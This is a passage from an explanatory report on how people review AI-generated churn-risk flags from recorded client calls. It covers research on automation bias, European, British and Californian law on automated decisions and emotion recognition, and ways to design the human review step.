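When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had given the mark. The unadjusted difference in averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. The researchers highlight a figure of 22%, which comes from a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other factors. When the mark was too lenient, thinking an AI had given it made no significant difference, but this estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41.

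The distances matter more than the label. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points away from the fair mark. Even when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague, they ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away, with the correct answers listed in front of them. No group graded the exercise without seeing a mark first, so it isn't certain how much of this was due to the 5. But the result suggests that a company wouldn't solve the problem by hiding that a flag came from software.

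Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI label mainly to perceived competence, which accounts for about 73% of it in their analysis. This explanation is less certain than the main result because they asked about competence after the teachers had graded. The teachers also rated the human marker as more competent than the AI whether or not the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin when it was.

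In their second and third experiments, Vicente and Matute also compared two types of error. The AI gave some participants only false positives (healthy samples labelled as diseased) and others only false negatives. Participants followed the false positives slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant in either experiment. It was close to significant in the third (p = 0.06), so a small effect is still possible.

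The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the Greek experiment compared an AI with a colleague, while the Spanish ones compared two kinds of mistake by the same AI. A harsh mark also differs from a positive diagnosis, which a doctor may accept to be on the safe side. A false churn flag resembles both. An account manager might approve it to be safe, since one needless call does little harm, or because a strict verdict sounds competent.

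According to Romeo and Conti, Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more difficulty noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm. This suggests that account managers may struggle to spot the 16 leavers the AI didn't flag.

### Experts and enthusiasts

Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but not nearly enough to rely on. In another study that Romeo and Conti review, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms assessed correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) found much the same with 30 doctors reading heart traces. A wrong automatic diagnosis reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology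 and from 86% to 27% among the others.

Of these studies, Keding and Meissner's (2021) is the closest to a commercial decision. They asked 150 senior executives to decide on research and development investments. AI advice improved the executives' decisions and made them more confident, but it also led them to overestimate how reliable the AI was.

Familiarity with technology helps reviewers less than knowledge of the subject does. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, but no clear effect on the others. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of these groups may not differ from each other. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew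 a lot struck the best balance.

Telling reviewers that the software makes mistakes may not be enough. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the Greek experiment, Megalokonomou argues that people also need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The third Deusto experiment supports her view that a warning has limits, but neither experiment tested the training she recommends.

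### When people don't defer

Romeo and Conti describe three studies that looked for automation bias and did not find it. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people predictions of teachers' performance and asked them to make decisions about the teachers' jobs. People didn't follow the predictions uniformly, but when the predicted performance was poor, they were more inclined to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found that people mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought.

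This *selective adherence* is harder to notice than blanket approval because the reviewer does override some flags. In the earlier example of uneven transcription, one group of clients had 83 false flags and the other had 55. If a reviewer finds the first group's contacts blunt or difficult and confirms half of that group's false flags, but only 30% of the second group's, 41 and 17 false flags remain. The disparity grows from one and a half times as many false flags for the first group to two and a half times as many.

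Public officials say that they rarely defer to the algorithmic decision tools they use at work. Most of those Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* said they combined the tool with their own judgment, and the next most common response was to ignore it. Interviews are weaker evidence than experiments here, because someone swayed by the tool may sincerely describe the resulting judgment as their own. Self-reports still have some value, since people in the Deusto experiments who followed the wrong advice more often also tended to say that they had followed the AI more.

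There is also good evidence that experts give software too little weight. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions didn't improve performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

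The second mistake is easy to make with churn flags. The clinics' score of 38% already includes 0.9 for negative calls. Suppose the reviewer plays the recording, hears the director complain about the invoice, and treats this as new evidence. The complaint is real, but adding 0.9 a second time would make the estimate less accurate, raising the risk to 60%, just above the 59% at which a discount becomes better than a plain call.

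Radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions in one experiment and gave good ones too little weight in another. The same person can do both, because someone who gives an AI less weight than its record deserves may still give it enough to be misled when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues found something similar in radiologists, who rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway.

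Some of the conflict also comes from how researchers count errors. The most common measure in the studies that Romeo and Conti review is how often people agree with a wrong recommendation. Unless a study also has a group that works without the AI, this measure includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. Only 4% would have done so in the third Deusto experiment, so nearly all of the agreement was due to the AI. The share could be far higher for an ambiguous client call.

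### Whether a reviewer improves on the software

A company that already has the software needs to know whether adding a reviewer gives better results than the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The effect size (Hedges' g) was −0.23, which means the gap between the averages was about a quarter of the typical spread of individual results.

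In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), so roughly, the average person with AI outperformed 70% of those working alone. But people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

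This newer figure has some weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the negative result rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step. The researchers also left out experiments with simple predictive models, so the result is more relevant to a language model's verdict on a call than to a churn score from logistic regression. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments agree.

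An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether a reviewer helps may therefore depend on the flag. Listening to the clinics' call reveals the software's mistake. But with the polite client whose log-ins have dropped, a reviewer who trusts a friendly call over the flag is relying on the weaker evidence.

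### What is different about client calls

No one in these experiments checked flags on client calls. Romeo and Conti name fields covering 26 of their 35 studies: healthcare, national security, finance, public administration, human resources and mental healthcare. We therefore have to infer from other kinds of work how often people approve wrong churn flags, and calls differ from that work in ways that probably make the reviewer's job harder.

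**The reviewer often reads instead of listening.** The teachers in Greece had the student's work in front of them, and the Deusto participants had the tissue sample, but a reviewer of calls may have only a score, a snippet and a summary, all produced by the software under review. If the transcript names the wrong speaker, the snippet and the summary will too. All three then agree because they share the same error, and a reviewer may take that agreement as confirmation.

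Listening to the clinics' call would take eighteen minutes, and reading a summary takes twenty seconds. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring, people looked at the underlying information less when the screen condensed it more, which suggests that condensed displays discourage checking. Their decisions didn't get worse, but a condensed display of correct data is less dangerous than a summary of a faulty transcript.

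**Reviewers find out months later whether a flag was right.** In the Deusto experiments, the right answer was visible in each picture, and most people noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong. A reviewer who approves the clinics' flag won't know for ten weeks whether the clinics renew. By then the reviewer will have reviewed perhaps 200 other flags and forgotten why they approved this one, which makes it hard to learn from a mistake.

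Even then, the outcome is misleading. Suppose the vendor offers a discount to all 182 clients whose flags the hasty reviewer confirmed, 58 of them true and 124 false. The discount keeps 30% of the first group, or 17 clients, and the other 124 were going to stay anyway, so about 141 of the 182 renew, or 78%. The reviewer sees most flags followed by a discount and a renewal, and can easily conclude that the flags were right and the discounts worked. In fact, 88% of those renewals came from falsely flagged clients who would have renewed without a discount.

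A correct flag can look like a failure. If a reviewer confirms the flag and the client leaves anyway, the sales manager sees that the company offered a discount and still lost the client. A reviewer whose bonus depends on renewals would do better by confirming wrong flags on contented clients, who are likely to renew anyway.

**The account manager has a stake in the outcome of the review.** Companies often ask account managers to check flags on their own clients, with good reason. The clinics' account manager could dismiss this flag faster than anyone else, because he would recognise his own sentence in the snippet and he knows that the chain always asks for other quotes.

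A reviewer who manages the client's account also has reasons to dismiss correct flags. A flag suggests that he has neglected the client, and it may count against him in his appraisal. He may sincerely believe the relationship is fine because the client has been polite to him. Research on selective adherence suggests that he would accept flags that fit this view and find fault with the others.

An account manager who reviews flags on his own clients can also benefit from confirming a wrong one. If a churn-risk flag lets him offer a discount that his manager would otherwise refuse, confirming it makes the renewal easier, and he may get credit for saving a client who was never going to leave. An account manager with a sales target might therefore confirm the flag on a client who is only haggling, but dismiss the flag on a client he has neglected.

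## What the law asks when a flag affects a client or an employee

The strictest European rules on automated decisions apply only when no person plays a real part in the decision. A company that relies on its reviewers to stay outside those rules therefore needs reviewers who do more than click "approve". Other rules apply to the recorded call no matter how good the reviewers are.

Most of these rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar law that the UK kept after Brexit. Both protect people, not companies. The chain of veterinary clinics has no rights under them, but its operations director does, because the recording of her voice and the label on her words are data about her. The account manager has rights under them too. When the client is a private customer of a bank or phone company, the call, the flag and the contract all concern the same person,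 so the law offers that customer more.

### The Budapest Bank case

On 8 February 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, ruled against Budapest Bank over software that ranked the bank's callers by how unhappy they sounded. NAIH had learned of the practice during another case and opened an investigation in 2021.

The bank recorded all its customer-service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary that NAIH supplied to the European Data Protection Board's website. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds that it measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. Designated employees used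 the list to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

NAIH's *Annual report 2021* lists the bank's purposes as quality control, preventing complaints and churn, and making its staff more efficient. The bank also used the results to assess the employees who took the calls.

The privacy notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints, but not voice analysis or customer retention. The bank knew for years that it was not properly informing customers or giving them a way to object. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said that telling customers about the analysis would have made the introduction to each call too long.

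The bank also had no valid legal ground for the analysis. It relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground that requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. The bank had established only that the analysis served its own interests, and it hadn't assessed its interest in keeping customers separately from its interest in running more efficiently. In its impact assessment, it rated the analysis as high-risk but proposed no real remedy. NAIH concluded that only free and informed consent could have justified the analysis, and the bank had never asked for it.

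Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH also treated customer retention as a marketing purpose. This matters for churn flags because the GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing. For most other uses based on legitimate interests, a person has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. If a retention call is marketing, the clinics' operations director could keep her data out of the vendor's retention campaigns by emailing an objection, without giving a reason.

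The software's accuracy also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that NAIH found the software predicted customers' emotions poorly and considered such analysis justified only in rare situations, such as treating certain patients. A tool that doesn't work can't be a proportionate way to achieve anything, so error rates are legal evidence as well as a business concern. The Dutch authority's later doubts about emotion recognition would matter for the same reason.

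DLA Piper advises companies to test flagging software on non-personal data first, and on real calls only if it passes. That protects clients, but the software often does better on acted speech than on real calls, so passing a first test on acted speech is weak evidence that it will work with clients.

NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, inform customers properly and let them object. For employees, it limited the analysis to what was necessary and required the bank to tell them about it and its consequences. It did not ban keyword analysis or AI as such.

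NAIH also fined the bank HUF 250 million (about €650,000), which its *Report on its activities in 2022* (2023) describes as a record. The fine made up nearly two-thirds of NAIH's total for that year, which CMS's *Hungary* (2024), a law firm's guide to enforcement, puts at about HUF 387 million.

The fine has probably survived a court challenge. Liber and Bereczki (2025) write in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court upheld the decision, but they don't name the court or give a date. CMS wrote in 2024 that companies had appealed against the highest Hungarian fines "quite successfully", without identifying which. But CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) still lists the Budapest Bank fine as the country's highest, at the full amount. It also reports that NAIH has since reviewed how banks use AI, including how they check their models' accuracy.

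### Whether a ranked list is an automated decision

The bank claimed in its impact assessment that the system involved no automated decision-making. According to Lewis Silkin, NAIH disagreed, reasoning that the ranking influenced the employees who chose whom to call and that a decision counts as automated if software contributes to it. NAIH also considered the effect on customers significant.

The law firm Lewis Silkin objects that Article 22 of the GDPR, the main rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". At the bank, the list went to an employee before any client was called. The firm also questions the finding of a significant effect.

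The objection is valid for Article 22, but NAIH doesn't seem to have based its decision on that article. It concluded early on that the system made no direct decisions, and did not assess the case under Article 22. Neither of its published summaries lists the article among those the bank infringed, and its annual report describes the ranking as a suggestion.

These accounts are compatible if NAIH used "automated decision-making" in a wider sense. Article 35, for example, requires an impact assessment when a company bases significant decisions on a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, and it doesn't contain the word "solely". NAIH may have meant the term in this sense, since the dispute arose over the bank's impact assessment.

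Lewis Silkin's objection gives companies little reassurance. The bank's employees chose whom to call, but the bank still lost because of its failures on notice, the right to object and legal basis.

### What the SCHUFA ruling changed

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes it as a prohibition in principle, meant to stop people from becoming mere objects of a machine's decision. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

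Token human involvement is not enough to avoid Article 22, according to EDPB guidance summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022). Under the guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have applied this strictly. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked after its software pointed to fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role was more than symbolic.

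The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions.

The Court rejected this argument and held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score itself had a significant effect. If only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants might not be able to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender wouldn't know and the agency wouldn't have to explain it. The Court therefore held that calculating the score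 is an automated decision in its own right if another company "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

This brings the law closer to the view that Lewis Silkin attributed to NAIH. But the company must still rely heavily on the score, not just let it influence a human choice, and the effect must be significant.

The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. If a company runs churn software on its own clients, itself or through a supplier, the more direct question is whether its reviewers make a real decision. The Court's reasoning still suggests that a reviewer's formal approval at the end doesn't help much if it nearly always follows the score.

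The hasty reviewer in the earlier example confirmed 90% of all flags, and the careful one confirmed 49%. The Court gave no percentage, and a high approval rate could mean that the software is good. But the hasty reviewer confirmed true and false flags equally often, so the company would have trouble arguing that the review added anything.

### Which effects are significant

A call-back almost certainly doesn't significantly affect the customer. It may annoy them, but it doesn't change their contract or take anything away. Typical cases under Article 22 are more serious. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) gives credit checks before a loan and automated aptitude tests for job applicants as examples.

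Discounts are also usually too small to have a significant effect. A private customer who pays £30 a month and misses a 15% discount loses £54 a year. Under the EDPB's guidance, personalised prices can have a significant effect if they are so high that they effectively shut someone out of a product or service. A missed discount would seldom do that, but a demand for payment in advance might if the customer has little money.

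A refused renewal is much more likely to qualify under Article 22. In a later case from Austria (C-203/22), a mobile operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Austrian court had already held that the customer was owed the explanation required for an Article 22 decision, and the EU Court ruled on what that explanation must contain. Article 22 can therefore apply even to a fairly cheap contract, although the EU Court didn't have to decide whether the effect was significant.

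The EU Court also held in 2025 that a mathematical formula alone is not an adequate explanation. The company has to explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, and it may help to show how different data would have changed the result. A private customer in the clinics' position could then learn that a neutral label on one call would have kept the score below the flag threshold, which they would need to know to find the misplaced sentence.

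If the vendor refused to renew the clinics' own contract, Article 22 would not apply, because the decision would affect a company. It could apply if the client were a vet trading under her own name.

The account manager has a stronger case under Article 22, because a decision to dismiss him, refuse him a promotion or cut his bonus affects him personally, and few would call the effect minor. If software counts negative calls and sets his bonus from the total, his sympathetic remark to the director could reduce his pay, and Article 22 would apply unless someone properly reviewed the result. A year of such labels could have a large enough effect for the article to apply, though a single label probably wouldn't.

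### The EU ban on reading employees' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if its system's output is used inside the EU, so the clinics' British vendor would need to consider the ban if it had clients or staff there.

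Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, but may use it to track customers' anger or impatience, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers. The guidelines allow a narrow exception for training employees, provided that the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect appraisals, promotion or other parts of the employment relationship. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify for the exception for medical or safety reasons.

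The distinction between employees and customers is harder to apply when a recording mixes both voices. If the software attributes some of the account manager's speech to the client, it will infer the account manager's emotions even though it is meant to analyse only the client's. The Commission gives another example, of cameras that look for suspicious customers in a shop or bank, and says the system must not track employees. A company would be safer recording the speakers on separate channels and analysing only the client's channel.

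**Text and voice.** The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data from the technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Tone of voice counts as biometric data but the words in a transcript do not, so the Commission's guidelines treat the analysis of written text as outside the ban. A program that labels "it's been a frustrating few months for you" as negative from the transcript alone is therefore allowed, even if the speaker is an employee.

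The ban refers to inferring emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits it to emotions inferred from biometric data, based on the definition and the Act's introductory remarks. This is reasonable, but the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU Court could interpret the ban more broadly. A company that uses software to label employees "angry" or "frustrated" from transcripts is therefore taking a small legal risk, and the labels are of doubtful value.

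The definition also includes intentions. If a program uses a client's voice to infer that the client means to leave, it is probably an emotion recognition system, even if the word "emotion" appears nowhere in the product. Since 2 August 2026, a company using such a system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. Telling clients "We record calls for quality purposes" would not meet this duty, just as it would not have satisfied NAIH.

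The table shows how the AI Act treats the main uses, assuming the Commission's reading is right. The GDPR applies to all of them.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infer an employee's emotions from voice | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Infer a client's emotions or intentions from voice | Allowed with notice; high-risk |
| Appraise an employee from transcripts | Allowed; high-risk |
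| Forecast a client's churn from transcripts | Allowed; usually not high-risk |

### High-risk systems and automation bias

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex to the Act lists emotion recognition, systems that assess the creditworthiness of private individuals, and systems that companies use to monitor and evaluate workers or to decide on their promotion, dismissal or conditions of work. A churn forecast drawn from transcripts isn't on the list, but the same software could become high-risk when a sales manager starts using its call labels in appraisals.

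These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company should check whether the Commission has adopted a final version before relying on an example in them, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

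Article 14 of the Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Under a separate article, the company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them support. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system.

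In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act puts the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. For example, the developer of call software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a company that uses the software from giving a reviewer 60 flags to clear in one morning.

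They also point out that the duty is hard to enforce. The Act requires developers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, not to reduce it, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a reviewer who approved a wrong flag was aware of the bias. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

The Deusto experiments support the criticism, because participants who had noticed the AI's mistakes still often followed its wrong advice. A warning is also easy to provide, so a developer would be tempted to do nothing more.

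Article 14 requires more than awareness. Reviewers must also be able to interpret an output correctly, which could mean having the audio next to the snippet. That would have exposed the error in the clinics' case. It won't be clear until after December 2027 whether regulators will read the article this generously.

### British and Californian tests of human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a company must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal data. Churn scoring is profiling if the score concerns a person, so the more a reviewer relies on the score, the weaker the case that the review was meaningful. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further,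 but the government can do so by regulation.

The new law is more permissive than the EU's. A British company may make significant decisions automatically on any valid legal ground, including in most cases its legitimate interests, if it provides safeguards. These require it to tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Recorded calls can easily contain such data, for example when a customer explains that she fell behind with payments because she was in hospital.

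California's rules, which its privacy agency completed in September 2025, are more specific about the reviewer. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

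The hasty reviewer would fail this test, because approving a flag after a glance at the snippet involves no analysis. A more diligent reviewer who read only the snippet, the score and an AI-written summary could also fail, because they hadn't listened to the recording, the obvious source of other information. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to dismiss a flag would lack the required authority, however carefully they listened.

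California has the clearest test for reviewers, but its rules cover fewer decisions, namely those to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, or employment and pay. The UK kept the EU's wording, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects but does not list them. The table shows which decisions the rules would probably cover if nobody properly reviewed the flag.

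| Decision based on a call | EU and UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Call a client back | No | No |
| Offer or withhold a small discount | Probably not | No |
| Refuse to renew a private customer's phone contract | Probably | No |
| Close a private customer's loan account | Yes | Probably |
| Refuse to renew a company's contract | No | No |
| Cut an employee's bonus | Yes | Yes |

For most business-to-business churn flags, then, none of these tests of human involvement applies to what happens to the client. The vendor still needs a reviewer, because it could lose money by offering the clinics a needless discount or dropping them as a client.

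When a flag affects an employee and California's rules apply, the company must tell the employee before it uses the software for a significant decision, explain on request how it used the output, and in many cases let the employee opt out. Companies that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California also requires a risk assessment, even if a person reviews the flags, before a company uses automated processing to infer how well an employee performs from systematic observation. Routine analysis of recorded calls may well count as systematic observation.

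## Designing the review step

The law rarely dictates how a company should review its churn flags, so the company usually has to decide for itself which actions need a reviewer, which flags the reviewer sees, what appears on the screen and in what order, and who does the job. It makes sense to start with the actions, because some don't need a review and others shouldn't be based on a flag, even a reviewed one.

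### Sorting the actions

A wrong flag does harm only when someone acts on it, and the amount of harm depends on the action. The table sorts the main actions by how much harm they do if the flag is wrong and how easily the company can undo them.

| Action | Cost if the flag is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the client up the call-back queue | Another client waits | Yes | Follow the flag |
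| Make a courtesy call | £200 of working time | Mostly | May follow the flag |
| Escalate to a senior manager | Senior time and a puzzled client | Not easily | Review first |
| Offer a discount | £700, including the call | Not without annoying the client | Review first |
| Refuse renewal or ask for payment in advance | The client loses its usual terms | Hardly | Never on a flag alone |
| Discipline an employee or cut a bonus | Pay, reputation, perhaps a job | Hardly | Never on a flag |

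In the example portfolio, calling all 202 flagged clients earns £23,600 without a reviewer. A careful reviewer would add about £14,200, so review is worthwhile even for calls, but a vendor with nobody to spare can do without it. The call should be one that an account manager might make anyway, to ask how the software is working and whether anything needs fixing. It shouldn't prompt the client to compare prices, as the calls in the South American experiment may have done.

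Offering all 202 clients a discount loses £23,000, so discounts need a reviewer. Escalation costs less, but a senior manager who calls a client out of concern can't easily undo the call.

Human review would not make churn flags a sound basis for disciplining employees. A churn flag is a forecast about a client, and even a correct one is poor evidence about the employee on the call, since the client may be leaving because a competitor is cheaper. If a manager thinks a call went badly, they should listen to all of it and judge it as they would have without the software.

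The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also thinks that some uses of software are unacceptable even with human review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example of a system that organisations should reject outright.

### Choosing which flags a person sees

The vendor could review all 202 flags. The earlier estimate of 67 hours assumed 20 minutes per flag, but 15 may be enough if the recording is cued up on the same screen as the account history. The review would then take about 50 hours and, at £40 an hour, cost about £2,000, or £10 a flag.

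If the vendor has too few reviewers, it can skip reviewing the flags where review makes the least difference. The two higher thresholds described earlier divide the flags into three bands. The last column shows what a careful reviewer, who confirms 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones, adds per flag if the only possible action is a call.

| Score | Flags | Would leave | Would stay | Share leaving | Gain from review, per flag |
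|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 28 | 18 | 61% | £6 |
| Middle | 44 | 16 | 28 | 36% | £60 |
| Low | 112 | 20 | 92 | 18% | £79 |

Without a reviewer, the vendor would call clients in the high and middle bands but not the low band, because a call breaks even at a 20% risk of leaving. The reviewer adds most in the low band, by finding 18 of the 20 clients who would leave. In the high band, a review adds £6 and costs £10, so the vendor should call those clients without a review. That leaves 156 flags to review, which would take 39 hours.

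This is a form of *selective prediction*, in which software decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to someone else. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the software decides. Here it is 84%, made up of the 46 accounts with high scores and the 798 without a flag. The software is wrong about 34 of these 844 accounts, or 4%, compared with 15% if it decided all 1,000. But the 4% is low largely because most unflagged accounts are easy, and 18 of the 46 flags that nobody checks are wrong.

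Which flags to leave unreviewed also depends on how the vendor can respond to them. If the vendor can offer discounts as well as calls, mistakes cost more, and reviewing a high-band flag is worth about £120, more than reviewing one in either of the other bands.

Selective prediction uses only the software's confidence score, while *learning to defer* also considers the reviewer's abilities. The software is trained on the reviewer's past decisions and hands over the cases that the reviewer is more likely than the software to get right.

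Suppose the vendor has 200 flags and time to review half of them. For 100 flags, the score comes mainly from what the client said. The software gets 60 of these right, and a reviewer who listens to the calls would get 85 right. For the other 100, the score comes mainly from falling log-ins. The software gets 55 of these right, and the reviewer, who hears only a friendly conversation, would get 50 right.

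Selective prediction sends the reviewer the flags based on log-ins, because the software has lower confidence in them. This gives 110 correct decisions out of 200, five fewer than with no reviewer. Learning to defer sends the reviewer the flags based on calls instead, which gives 140 correct decisions.

A vendor with 202 flags a year can't train such a system, because training takes many reviewed flags with known outcomes and has to start again whenever the reviewer changes. But the vendor can approximate one with a simple rule, such as sending a person every flag whose score comes mainly from the call. The clinics' flag would qualify, because negative calls and the mention of rival suppliers added 1.7 to the sum, while falling log-ins added only 0.4.

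The EDPS warns that automated systems don't necessarily pass unusual cases to a person unless someone has built a mechanism for it. It describes a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. For client calls, the software could send a reviewer any flag that depends on a mixed recording, a bad line, or a snippet that doesn't match the transcript.

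Poor calibration undermines both methods. Suppose the software is overconfident and gives the 44 middle flags high scores too. If the vendor offers a discount to every high-scoring client without review, it loses £1,200 on these 44, while plain calls would have earned £7,200. If scores are too low, flags that didn't need checking fill the reviewer's queue.

Even when scores are well calibrated on average, a misheard negation can produce a flag with a very high score, which would then skip review. The vendor should therefore require a review before any discount, whatever the score, and have someone check a few of the high-scoring flags that lead only to calls.

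### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers who see the score first may never form their own view. *Cognitive forcing* means designing the screen or procedure so that people have to think about a case before they accept the computer's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of showing an AI's suggestions to 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or make their own choice first.

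| When the AI chose the wrong ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Participants chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing clearly helped, but people working without the AI still did much better on these meals. The share of participants who followed the AI on the whole decision, including the substitute, fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't significant. Over all the meals, participants chose the right ingredient only 57% of the time with forcing, compared with 56% without it, so they probably lost a little by doubting the AI when it was right.

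The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer judging first over a short wait. People who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole decision right on 2% of the misleading meals without forcing and 11% with it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant.

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They were less likely to follow wrong suggestions when shown part of an explanation than when shown none, but a full explanation worked better than a partial one. *Who Does What?*, a survey of the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that some studies found cognitive forcing could make automation bias worse.

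The case for judging a call before seeing the AI's label is stronger when the label is a matter of opinion, as sentiment often is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 subjective judgments about texts, some with a language model's suggestions in view. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these assisted labels, its F1 rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. If a company's reviewers see the AI's label first, their agreement with it may likewise make the AI look more accurate than it is.

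Asking reviewers to judge a call before they see the AI's flag also has a drawback. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. A reviewer who has just written "friendly call, no risk" may therefore be harder to persuade that the client's falling log-ins matter. It is better to ask reviewers for a provisional estimate than for a verdict.

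Even when the score is hidden, a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged accounts knows before opening each one that the software flagged it. Mixing in some unflagged accounts makes the reviewer less certain.

### What a snippet can prove

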